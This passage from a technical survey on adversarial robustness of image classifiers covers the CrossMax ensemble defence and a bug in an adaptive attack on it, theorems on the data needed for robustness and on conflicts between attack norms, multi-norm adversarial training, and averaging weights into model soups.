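CrossMax also makes the gradient harder to use. In the table, the cat's score is 0 and stays 0 under any small change to the logits, because A and B both still favour the cat. The score's gradient is therefore zero, and an attack can get a direction only from the other classes' scores. Each of those scores depends on at most two classifiers at a time, and when the attack changes their outputs, the score can come to depend on different classifiers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan count this "cat-and-mouse" effect as an advantage. It slows down an attack that follows the gradient, but that could be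 gradient masking.

### The accuracies reported in August 2024

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, with an l-infinity budget of 8. This version runs the two self-adjusting PGD attacks and averages the gradient over several random draws, but leaves out the gradient-free Square Attack. The table gives their results without adversarial training. "Three snapshots" means that they saved one network after each of its last three rounds of training and combined the copies with CrossMax.

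| Model | Clean | Robust, as reported | Robust, after both attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, one network | 89.17% | 41.44% | 21.88% |
| CIFAR-10, three snapshots | 91.06% | 67.97% | 59.38% |
| CIFAR-10, layers of one network | 87.14% | 53.12% | 43.75% |
| CIFAR-10, layers of three networks | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% |
| CIFAR-100, one network | 65.70% | 25.00% | 13.28% |
| CIFAR-100, three snapshots | 66.63% | 47.66% | 37.50% |
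| CIFAR-100, layers of one network | 65.71% | 46.29% | 30.08% |
| CIFAR-100, layers of three networks | 67.71% | 48.16% | 37.32% |

The headline figures of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 thus come from three separately trained networks. Adding light adversarial training with FGSM raised them to 78.13% and 51.28%. The best networks on RobustBench at the time scored 73.71% and 42.67%.

The snapshot results are suspicious. Copies of a network from neighbouring rounds of training are nearly identical and should share most of their adversarial examples, yet combining three of them raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 26 points. Fort and Lakshminarayanan called this kind of gain "somewhat surprising". When Grefenstette and colleagues combined two separately trained robust networks, the gain was three points.

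The last two columns differ because of the random noise. AutoAttack counts an image as a failure once an attack has fooled the network. The reported figures appear to come from rerunning the attacked images with fresh noise, after which some no longer fooled the network. The higher figure applies to an attacker who gets one attempt, and the lower one to an attacker who can keep trying. The lower figure may also include some errors caused by the noise alone. For a network without randomness, the two counts are the same. Whether the CIFAR-100 result is a record depends on which figure is used, since 48.16% is above the previous best of 42.67% and 37.32% is below it.

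Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked CrossMax for gradient masking. They replaced the last step with a plain average, reasoning that robustness would collapse if that step had been hiding the gradient. On a CIFAR-100 ensemble with light adversarial training, accuracy under attack fell from 57.81% to 39.06%, which they did not consider a collapse. But both versions included the random noise, so the check could not detect any masking the noise caused.

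### The adaptive attack and its bug

The defence also seemed convincing because attacks on it produced meaningful pictures, whereas attacks on ordinary networks usually produce what looks like noise. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan allowed pixel changes of up to 128 on the 0-to-255 scale, an attack divided a pear into two apples and made an elephant green and spiky, like a dinosaur. They proposed that a network whose adversarial examples make sense to people will also be robust.

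Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, concluding that the randomness and the method of combining the layers both masked the gradient. The group included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had helped to break ADP and other ensembles. They used standard adaptive techniques instead of AutoAttack's fixed procedure, and refined each perturbation over as many as 20 rounds. The first version of the paper reported accuracy close to zero.

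Fort could not reproduce this result with an attack that tracked the size of the perturbation, and then found the error in the group's code. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that each round limited the change to 8, but measured it from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. The largest change was about 15.8 after two rounds, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four, and it could reach 160 after 20. Accuracy near zero under changes that large does not measure robustness at a budget of 8.

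Zhang agreed with this assessment by email on December 10, 2024, and Tramèr publicly called the error "an unfortunate mistake" two days later. The group released a corrected version of their paper in early 2025.

### The figures that survive

The table shows the results for both datasets at a budget of 8. Zhang's group trained their own copies of the defence from the public code, so their AutoAttack scores differ from the original ones.

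| Model and test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, layers of three networks, AutoAttack | 71.88% | 48.16% |
| Zhang and colleagues' copy, AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues' copy, corrected adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Fort's stronger version, adaptive attack | not reported | above 20% |

The corrected attack still lowered robust accuracy by 51 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images, but the resulting standard error of about three points is far too small to explain these drops. The defence therefore has some robustness, as Fort maintains, but much less than AutoAttack indicated. In tests by Li, Liu and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a far smaller network, scored 48.04% on CIFAR-10 and 24.68% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack.

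Fort's figure of more than 20% comes from a version that uses all 54 layers of the ResNet152. Fort says the version that Zhang's group attacked was a quick demonstration. The two results are compatible because the models and the attacks differed. But Fort calls the figure preliminary and does not give the number of test images or the details of the attack. Other researchers would need to attack the same 54-layer model to find out how much of the difference comes from the extra layers. There is no corresponding figure for CIFAR-10, or for the ensemble of three networks behind the original headline results.

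### Testing a defence with many parts

It is hard even to know which version of such a defence to test. Jabary (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, a master's thesis at ETH Zurich and TU Wien, reproduced the method and found that the public code randomly shuffled the order of the resolutions, among other features the paper did not mention. Jabary compared training with and without three additions: the random changes to the image, the shuffling, and light adversarial training with FGSM. All three together worked best, while shuffling alone reduced robustness.

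On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of models trained without the three additions could fall close to zero under PGD aimed at the last layer or at intermediate layers. Jabary concluded that the architecture does not provide strong robustness without adversarial training. This conflicts with the main claim made in August 2024, although the test does not separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the other two additions.

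Jabary also found that attacks on the whole ensemble were generally ineffective, although attacks on individual layers could work very well. An attacker who targets the whole ensemble should do at least as well as one who targets a part of it, so this pattern suggests that CrossMax was masking the gradient. Jabary instead treats the pattern as evidence in favour of the defence.

The amount of computation needed for testing adds to the uncertainty. An attack on a randomised network has to run the network many times to average out the noise, and each run of this ensemble involves many layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan needed several hours on a high-end GPU to test 1,024 images, and used only 128 for most of their final CIFAR-10 results. With 128 images, a score of 72% has a standard error of about four points. Adaptive attacks also need more custom code than AutoAttack, so mistakes like the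 one in the 20-round attack are more likely. Testers can catch that mistake with little extra computation by comparing every finished adversarial example with the original image.

### Attacks that also change what people see

Fort also objects to the budget used in robustness tests, which is based on the assumption that a change of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale never alters what a person sees. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two attacked images, one of a house and one of the sea, with a short list of classes. Most people called the house a road and the sea a mountain, as the network did. Fort argues that such cases should not count as failures of the network.

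The objection is fair for small, blurry photographs, where people may be unsure of the class even before an attack. But two chosen images cannot show how often it happens, and Fort reports no control test with the unaltered pictures. The objection is also unlikely to explain the low scores on CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained networks have kept more than 70% accuracy on that dataset under AutoAttack at the same budget, which suggests that most of the photographs remain recognisable after a change of that size.

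## Why robustness needs more data and why attack types conflict

An adversarially trained network can withstand attacks on nearly all its training images but only half of the test images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, suggest that the usual training sets are too small for robustness. They prove that, for a simple kind of data, robust accuracy requires many more examples than ordinary accuracy. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh proved, also for simple data, that resisting one attack type can leave a model vulnerable to another.

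Both proofs apply to every possible classifier, including distilled networks and ensembles. Robustness has turned out to be easier to achieve on real images than in the proofs. Additional training images have helped raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47% to 74%, and training one network on several attack types usually adds only 5 to 10 percentage points of error.

### The gap between training and test images

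Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified every training image correctly but only 47% of test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so the attack caused most of the test errors. In a similar experiment on MNIST, accuracy on attacked test images was about 90%, only slightly lower than on attacked training images.

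They also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of digits. The networks always needed many more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without an attack. On SVHN, accuracy without an attack stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did.

### The theorem

The main theoretical result concerns the Gaussian model. Each input is a list of d numbers that belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1 with equal probability:

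x = y θ + σ g

Here θ is a fixed list of numbers that the learner does not know. Its Euclidean length is about √d, so a typical entry has a size of about 1. The entries of g are independent random noise from the standard normal distribution, and σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). Schmidt and colleagues prove three things about this model, each up to constant factors:

- One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% ordinary error.
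- For an l-infinity budget ε of up to 1/4, about ε²√d examples are enough for at most 1% robust error. (For a very small ε, below about d^(−1/4)/4, one example is still enough.)
- With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 1/2. A classifier that always gives the same answer does as well.

The third statement assumes that σ is exactly a constant times d^(1/4) and that the entries of θ are themselves random. Together, the last two statements determine the number of examples needed for robustness almost exactly. If the dimension grows 100-fold, that number grows roughly tenfold, while one example remains enough for ordinary accuracy.

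### Why the number grows with the square root of the dimension

A simple learner averages y x over its n training examples. The result, w, equals θ plus noise of size σ/√n in each entry. To classify a new input, the learner takes the sign of the input's dot product with w. For an input of class +1, each of the d entries contributes about 1 on average, so the dot product is about d. The noise raises some contributions and lowers others, so most of it cancels.

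An attacker shifts every entry by ε in the direction that lowers the total, which reduces it by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. Absolute values do not cancel, so the noise in w adds up across entries and increases the reduction. When noise dominates, the reduction is about 0.8 · ε · σ · d / √n. The attack fails only if this is less than d, which requires n to exceed about 0.64 ε²σ². Since σ² grows in proportion to √d, the required n does too.

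Suppose that d is 1,000,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, σ is 15 and ε is 0.25. After training on one example, the total for a new input of class +1 averages 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of about 226,000, so ordinary errors are extremely rare. The attack lowers the total by about 3 million and succeeds almost every time. After nine examples, it lowers the total by about 1.02 million, which still fools the classifier on more than half of the inputs. After 25 examples, it lowers the total by about 630,000 and fails.

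No learning algorithm can avoid the problem. A learner's best estimate of θ after n examples has entries of typical size √(n / (σ² + n)), which is small when n is small. If every entry is below ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1. Given only the training examples, the two classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average. The theorem includes a logarithm because the largest of d random entries is somewhat larger than a typical one.

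This attack uses one perturbation per class, which depends on the training examples but not on the classifier. The attack therefore transfers between all classifiers trained on the same examples, so voting among them would not help. The bound also applies to distillation if the teacher and student learn from the same examples. A teacher trained on additional data could pass some of the benefit to the student.

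### Black-and-white data

Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every entry is either −1 or +1 and matches the pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But rounding each entry to −1 or +1 before classifying undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a single example is enough for robust accuracy too.

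MNIST resembles this model because most of its pixels are almost fully black or white. Adding a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The amount of data needed depends on the kind of data and on the architecture, and the theorem does not give a figure for photographs.

### Extra images without labels

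The additional examples do not need labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proved this for the Gaussian model. The learner trains a first classifier on a few labelled examples, uses it to label the rest, and averages y x over the newly labelled ones. If a third of these labels are wrong, the average still points in the direction of θ, with a third of its length, plus noise that shrinks as the number of examples grows. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently reached a similar result.

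Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, explain the effect by splitting robust error into two parts, ordinary accuracy and stability (whether the prediction stays the same under perturbation). Training for stability requires no labels.

Carmon and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra photographs from the much larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They labelled the photographs with an ordinary network, then trained a second network on all the images with the TRADES loss. This resembles distillation from a non-robust teacher, except that the teacher supplies only its top class. Compared with TRADES without the extra images, accuracy under the strongest PGD attack they tried rose from 55.4% to 62.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary training on the same images gave 96.4% clean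 accuracy and 0% under attack, so extra data does not replace adversarial training.

On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues trained on 531,000 additional images with the labels removed. Robust accuracy still rose by 4 to 10 points, and using the true labels added at most one more point.

### Generated images

Diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, can supply far more training data. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) call adversarial training on generated images arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting. They found that training the classifier's internal features to resemble those of the diffusion model helped further.

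According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 network trained on 300 million generated images and reaches 74% robust accuracy. This is the Bartoldson network that was a poor teacher for a ResNet-18. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The trend fitted to such networks levels off near 90%, which would take about 10³⁰ operations to reach, roughly a billion times as many. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attributes the plateau partly to perturbed images that also fool people.

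The diffusion model usually learns only from the original training images, so its success is hard to reconcile with the idea that CIFAR-10 is too small. Schmidt and colleagues' bound covers any procedure that starts from the same examples, including one that first trains an image generator on them. If 50,000 photographs contained too little information for robustness, generated images could not have helped much, so a large part of the 50-point gap probably came from how networks learned from those photographs.

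Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for two simple kinds of data, additional examples can widen the difference in clean accuracy between a robust network and an ordinary one. Their result concerns errors on unmodified inputs, so it does not contradict the findings about robust accuracy.

### The geometry of the norms

Robustness to one attack type would extend to another if the first type allowed every perturbation that the second does, but neither of the usual l-infinity and l2 budgets contains the other. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an l2 length of up to about 1.74 (√3072 × 8/255), while an l2 budget of 0.5 allows a single value to change by about sixteen times 8/255.

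The table compares the extremes on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Attack type | Largest change if every value changes equally | Largest change to a single value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| l-infinity, budget 8/255 | 8 | 8 |
| l2, budget 0.5 | 2.3 | 127.5 |
| l1, budget 12 | 1.0 | 255, for up to 12 values |

A linear classifier shows what these differences require of a network. If it multiplies the input values by weights wᵢ and adds up the results, the strongest attack of each type lowers its score by

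- l-infinity: ε∞ · Σ|wᵢ|
- l2: ε₂ · √(Σwᵢ²)
- l1: ε₁ · max|wᵢ|

Keeping the sum of the absolute weights small helps a model resist l-infinity attacks, and this favours relying on a few strong features. Resistance to l1 attacks depends instead on having no single large weight, which favours spreading the decision over many weak features.

The l2 attack falls between these extremes. Σwᵢ² is at most max|wᵢ| · Σ|wᵢ|, so at the budgets in the table, the l2 attack's effect is at most 0.81 times the geometric mean of the other two effects. A linear classifier that withstands both l1 and l-infinity attacks at these budgets therefore withstands the l2 attack too. With an l2 budget of 1.5, the factor rises to 2.4 and the bound no longer guarantees this.

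*RAMP* treats l1 and l-infinity as the main conflicting pair at the usual budgets. The linear calculation supports this choice better than the paper's own argument, which relies on the volume of the permitted regions, but in 3,072 dimensions the l2 region is larger than the l1 region.

### Mutually exclusive perturbations

Tramèr and Boneh call two attack types mutually exclusive perturbations if every classifier's error rate, averaged over the two types, is at least 1/C, where C is the number of classes. With two classes, this lower bound is 1/2, which a classifier can already achieve by always giving the same answer.

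They prove that this happens in a two-class model with one strong feature and many weak ones:

x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise

xᵢ = y η + standard normal noise, for i = 1 to d

Here η = α/√d for some constant α. Suppose that d is 10,000 and α is 3, so η is 0.03. A classifier can use either of two strategies:

- It can read only x₀. An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.06, cannot change the sign of x₀, but an l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn 1 into −1.
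- It can add up the weak features. Their sum averages 300 for class +1 with a standard deviation of 100, so the classifier is right 99.9% of the time. The l1 attacker can move the sum by only 2, but the l-infinity attacker can lower every feature by 0.06 and bring the average to −300.

No other strategy avoids the conflict. If the l-infinity attacker alters an input of class +1, x₀ is still +1 with probability p₀, and the weak features average −η. If the l1 attacker alters an input of class −1 by reversing x₀, the result has the same distribution. The two cases are indistinguishable, so any answer a classifier gives is wrong for one of them. The same is true with the classes exchanged. The error rates under the two attacks must therefore average at least 1/2.

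An ensemble of the two strategies is also a classifier, so it cannot do better. This is an exact case of Tramèr and Boneh's warning that an ensemble of specialists may be robust to neither attack type.

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that robustness to l-infinity perturbations conflicts nearly completely with robustness to small rotations or shifts. A shift can move the strong feature to one of N positions and hide it among the weak ones. The average error is then at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks as 1/√N.

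However, the conflict depends on the budgets. If the l1 budget in the first model were below 1, the attacker could not change the sign of x₀, and a classifier that used only x₀ would resist both attack types. Tramèr and Boneh caution that one cannot conclude from such simple data that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

### The added error on real images

To measure the conflict on CIFAR-10, they trained specialist wide residual networks, each on one attack type: l-infinity perturbations (budget 4/255), l1 perturbations (budget about 7.8), or rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to 3 pixels. They then trained networks on two types at once, using either the average or maximum loss over the two types. The table gives union accuracy for each pair of types. The last row gives the accuracy that one network could reach if it matched each specialist and its errors under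 the two types overlapped as much as possible.

| Training | l-infinity and l1 | l-infinity and rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| l-infinity only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other type only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, average loss | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both, maximum loss | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| No conflict | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The conflict added about 5 points of error in both cases, and 7.6 points on MNIST for l-infinity perturbations and rotations. Across the experiments, joint training usually added 5 to 10 points. This is much less severe than the complete failure in the two-class model, so real photographs must contain features that resist both attack types to some degree.

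The jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so their errors on test images were again failures to generalise. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they could not learn features that resist both types of attack.

Part of the loss may also come from the training method. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges. Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble could check for these pixels, sending images that have them to the rotation specialist and the rest to the l-infinity specialist. This would give the best possible average accuracy over the two attack types, but joint training did not find this solution. The ensemble might still do badly against an attacker who combined the two types.

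These combined attacks were stronger. When the attacker could split the perturbation budget between a rotation and l-infinity noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Combining l-infinity and l1 noise had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

### Illusory robustness on MNIST

Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on gradient-based l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks. The network seemed to resist all three, but its accuracy was only 52% under gradient-free attacks. Its apparent robustness to l1 and l2 attacks was largely gradient masking.

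The thresholding that makes MNIST easy to defend against l-infinity attacks also kept PGD from finding l1 and l2 attacks. The first layer learned filters that do not respond to a pixel until its value exceeds about 0.3, the l-infinity budget, so an l-infinity attacker cannot push a black pixel past the threshold. An l1 or l2 attacker can raise a few pixels much further, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so PGD has no direction to follow. Attacks that use only the predicted class can still find these larger changes.

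A network trained only on l-infinity perturbations had the same fault. Its training loss under gradient-based l1 and l2 attacks was even lower than that of networks trained on those attacks, but its union accuracy was 6.8%. PGD training, the most trusted defence in the field, can therefore reward gradient masking.

### Joint training by average, maximum and steepest descent

The average and maximum strategies both run a separate attack for each type. Pratyush Maini, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter proposed a third strategy, multi-steepest descent (MSD), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. It builds a single perturbation and chooses the norm again at every step:

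1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
2. For each norm, take the step that suits it. The l-infinity step moves every value equally, the l2 step follows the gradient itself, and the l1 step changes only the values with the largest gradients.
3. Project each result back into the permitted region for its norm.
4. Keep the result with the highest loss and start again from there.

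The perturbation can start as l-infinity noise and end as an l1 change to a few pixels. Running a separate attack for each norm would miss this path.

On MNIST, MSD reached a union accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for the maximum strategy and 34.9% for the average strategy. It was also easier to tune, since about 40% of its training runs exceeded 50%, whereas only 10% of the runs with the maximum strategy exceeded 40%. The MSD network had fewer thresholding filters, which fits the explanation for the gradient masking.

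The advantage on CIFAR-10 did not last. The table gives union accuracy for ResNet-18 networks. *RAMP* reports that Croce and Hein later trained the networks in the second column and tested them with AutoAttack.

| Strategy | Original tests | Later networks, AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 40.6% | 40.1% |
| Maximum | 34.9% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 47.0% | 43.9% |

The maximum strategy had apparently done badly in the first tests because of its training settings. E-AT, which needs less computation, picks l1 or l-infinity at random for each training step and reached 42.4%. *RAMP*'s method reached 44.6%. It uses the maximum over l1 and l-infinity attacks and adds a penalty for differences between the network's outputs under the two. The penalty applies only to images that the network classifies correctly under l-infinity attack. The method's lead over the plain maximum is no larger than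 the variation between training runs.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* also found only small differences between six ways of scheduling or combining several attack types. On CIFAR-10, their average robust accuracies ranged from 51.2% to 52.1%, compared with 33.5% for the original network. These are averages over attack types, so the union accuracies would be lower.

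### S2O and the best recent union accuracies

*S2O* modifies adversarial training by penalising correlations between a network's weights. It treats the weights as random variables and derives an upper limit on robust test error that depends on these correlations. Computing the correlations directly would take too much memory, so the method estimates them from the activations entering the last layer. The penalty makes each round of training about 20% longer.

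The penalty also narrows the gap between accuracy on training images and accuracy on test images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity attacks only, the gap under PGD fell from 9.6 to 6.4 points, and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 47.1% to 48.3%.

To defend against several attack types, *S2O* adds the penalty to RAMP. The table gives CIFAR-10 union accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 networks at two sets of budgets, both with an l1 budget of 12. The fine-tuned networks started from one already trained on l-infinity attacks.

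| Method | l-infinity 2/255, l2 0.5 | l-infinity 8/255, l2 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E-AT | 55.4% | 25.5% |
| Maximum | 56.4% | 35.6% |
| RAMP | 59.1% | 37.1% |
| RAMP with S2O | 59.9% | 37.5% |
| Maximum, fine-tuned | 60.0% | 36.6% |
| RAMP, fine-tuned | 60.1% | 36.9% |

S2O improves on RAMP by less than a point in both settings. The paper describes the results as state of the art, but in the first setting both fine-tuned networks had already scored slightly higher. E-AT does badly in the second setting because it never trains on l2 attacks, which are the strongest of the three when their budget is 1.5.

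Larger networks do better. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12, RAMP reached 53.3% by fine-tuning a WideResNet-70-16 that had been trained with extra data. A WideResNet-28-10 with extra data reached 52.7%, while a ResNet-50 without it reached 43.3%. Because the architectures also differ, these results do not show how much the extra data helped.

Union accuracy is lower on datasets with more classes. RAMP's best ImageNet network scored 29.1%. *Robust CurveMoE*, which routes each input to specialised subnetworks, scored 39.65% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 35.84% for MSD. On CIFAR-100 it scored 18.23%, compared with 15.21% for MSD.

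## Averaging the weights of networks trained against different attacks

Joint training requires the developer to choose the attack types, and the balance between them, before training starts. Weight averaging would let the developer choose afterwards, by training one network per attack type and mixing their parameters into a single network. Mixing usually fails for separately trained networks, but it can work for networks that share a robust starting point. In a 2023 study, such a mixture reached a union accuracy of 42.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.2% for training on every attack type at once.

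### Why the average of two good networks can be useless

The hidden units of a network have no fixed order. For example, a network with inputs a and b and two hidden units can compute max(a, 0) − max(b, 0). The first unit takes a as input and has an output weight of 1, and the second takes b and has an output weight of −1. A second network with the same units in the opposite order gives the same output for every input. If a developer averages the weights of the two networks, both hidden units take (a + b)/2 as input and both output weights are (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the averaged network always outputs 0.

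Researchers can reorder the units of different networks so that they match before averaging the weights, a step called alignment. *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning* (2025) tested this on four collections of networks. Even with alignment, the averaged networks were less accurate than single networks, so the order of the units cannot be the only obstacle.

In their survey of model fusion, Li and colleagues describe a measure of how badly two networks mix, the loss barrier:

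B = max over t of { L( tθ₁ + (1 − t)θ₂ ) − [ t L(θ₁) + (1 − t) L(θ₂) ] }

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two networks' parameters, L is the loss and t runs from 0 to 1. The barrier is the largest amount by which a mixed network's loss exceeds the same weighted average of the two original networks' losses. If the barrier is close to zero, every mixture is about as good as the originals.

Networks fine-tuned briefly from the same starting point tend to have a low barrier between them. Each parameter moves only a little, so each unit probably keeps its role in all the copies. *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) reports that averaging typically reduces accuracy only slightly when networks share part of their training, but that nobody has explained why it works so well.

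### A clean and a robust transformer

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, tried to average the weights of an ordinary vision transformer and an adversarially trained one. Both had about 86 million parameters and classified ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The attack was 40-step PGD with an l-infinity budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Share of the ordinary network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
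| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| 10% | 28.72% | 8.56% |
| 20% | 1.38% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 78.56% | 0.01% |
| 100% | 82.64% | 0.00% |

The equal mixture was barely better than guessing. Giving the ordinary network even a 10% share in the average removed most of the robust network's accuracy, with or without an attack.

Rebuffi and colleagues then trained a single transformer on clean and attacked images together. When it used the same parameters for both, its clean accuracy was 82.37% and its robust accuracy was zero. They therefore gave it adapters, small sets of parameters that differ between the two kinds of image while all other parameters are shared. The smallest adapter they tried was the classification token, a list of 768 trained numbers that enters the transformer along with the image patches. The network had one token for clean images and another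 for attacked ones.

These 768 extra numbers were enough to separate the two behaviours. With the clean token, the network reached 83.56% accuracy on clean images but had almost no robustness. With the robust token, it reached 77.69% on clean images and 49.87% under attack. Giving the attacked images slightly more weight in training raised accuracy under attack to 52.19%, four points below the network trained only on attacked images.

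The user of such a network has to choose a token for each image without knowing whether it has been attacked. Averaging the tokens removes this choice, and because the rest of the network is shared, averaging no longer destroys the network. In the version with more weight on attacked images, an equal mixture of the tokens had 81.49% clean accuracy, between the 78.25% of the robust token and the 83.76% of the clean one. Moving the mixture towards the robust token smoothly traded clean accuracy for robust accuracy.

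An ensemble that ran the network once with each token and averaged the predictions achieved a slightly better trade-off but took twice the computation. Rebuffi and colleagues acknowledge they have no theory of why so few parameters make such a difference.

### Robust model soups

"Model soup" is the usual name for a network made by mixing the parameters of several fine-tuned ones. Wortsman and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 for networks trained on the same task with different settings. A uniform soup averages all the networks equally, while a greedy soup adds a network only if doing so improves accuracy on held-out data. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), greedy soups consistently outperformed both uniform soups and the individual networks on ImageNet and its variants.

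Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, used networks that had learned to resist different attack types. Their method has three steps:

1. Train one network adversarially against a single attack type, for example l-infinity.
2. Make copies of it, and fine-tune each copy briefly with adversarial training on another type, for example l2 or l1.
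3. Choose weights and mix the parameters.

The parameters of the soup are

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ, with w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

A parameter that is 0.50 in the l-infinity network and 0.55 in the l1 network becomes 0.52 when the networks are weighted 0.6 and 0.4. The starting network has to be robust already, because brief fine-tuning does not work well on an ordinary one.

The table gives the set-ups.

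| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | WideResNet-28-10 | Vision transformer or ResNet-50 |
| Fine-tuning per attack type | 10 passes through the data | A third of a pass to 3 passes |
| l-infinity budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| l2 budget | 128/255 (about 0.5) | 4 |
| l1 budget | 12 | 255 |

With two attack types, the soups behaved much like the mixed tokens. As weight moved from the original l-infinity network to the copy fine-tuned for l1, accuracy under l-infinity attack fell steadily and accuracy under l1 attack rose. The soups did about as well as networks trained jointly on both types when one of the types was l2, but worse for l-infinity and l1, the two most different types.

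Soups of three networks gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues varied the mixing weights in steps of 0.2 and attacked each soup with 100 steps of Auto-PGD from five random starts. Soups between the three networks were the most robust to l2 attacks. Union accuracy was highest, at 42.0%, for a soup of only the l-infinity and l1 networks, which agrees with the earlier linear calculation for these budgets.

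Croce and colleagues call the 42.0% competitive with the 47.2% that the same architecture reached when they fine-tuned it on the strongest of the three attacks for each image. But a gap of more than five points is large in this field, so joint training is the better choice for a developer who knows the attack types beforehand. Soups are more useful when the balance between attack types may have to change, because the developer can adjust each network's share of the average without any training. The developer can also add a network for an attack type discovered later.

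A soup is also easier to test than an ensemble because, like a distilled student, it is one ordinary network.

### Soups that beat a specialist

In a few cases, a soup resisted an attack type better than the network trained for that type. On CIFAR-10, for example, the best soups were more robust to l2 attacks than the copy fine-tuned for l2, but that copy was a weak specialist because it had only ten passes of l2 training.

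The l-infinity result is more surprising, because the specialist was the fully trained starting network. Croce and colleagues mixed it with its l2 copy:

θ(w) = w · θ∞ + (1 − w) · θ∞→2

On CIFAR-10, l-infinity accuracy was highest at w = 0.9, so a 10% share of the l2 copy helped against l-infinity attacks. On ImageNet, the best w was above 1. For example, w = 1.2 gives 1.2θ∞ − 0.2θ∞→2 = θ∞ + 0.2(θ∞ − θ∞→2), which lies beyond the original network, in the direction away from the l2 copy. This is called extrapolation, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* cites gains from it in language models too.

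These gains may have other explanations. Averaging parameters often improves robustness by itself, as it did for one of Lee and Chung's students. A fairer comparison would mix the l-infinity network with a copy trained for ten more passes on l-infinity attacks. Trying many mixing weights and reporting the best also favours the soups slightly.

Rebuffi and colleagues also tried extrapolating with their two tokens. Going 5% beyond the clean token raised clean accuracy from 83.76% to 83.81%, and going 5% beyond the robust token raised robust accuracy from 52.19% to 52.26%. On the 50,000 validation images, these gains amount to about 25 and 35 images, too few to mean much.

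### Adjusting a soup to a new distortion

A soup has only a few mixing weights, so a developer can fit them to a new kind of image with very little data. Croce and colleagues made soups from four vision transformers: one robust to l-infinity attacks and three copies of it fine-tuned for l2 attacks, l1 attacks and clean images, respectively. They tried every combination of mixing weights between −0.4 and 1.4 in steps of 0.2, which gave 460 soups, and kept the one that classified the most sample images correctly.

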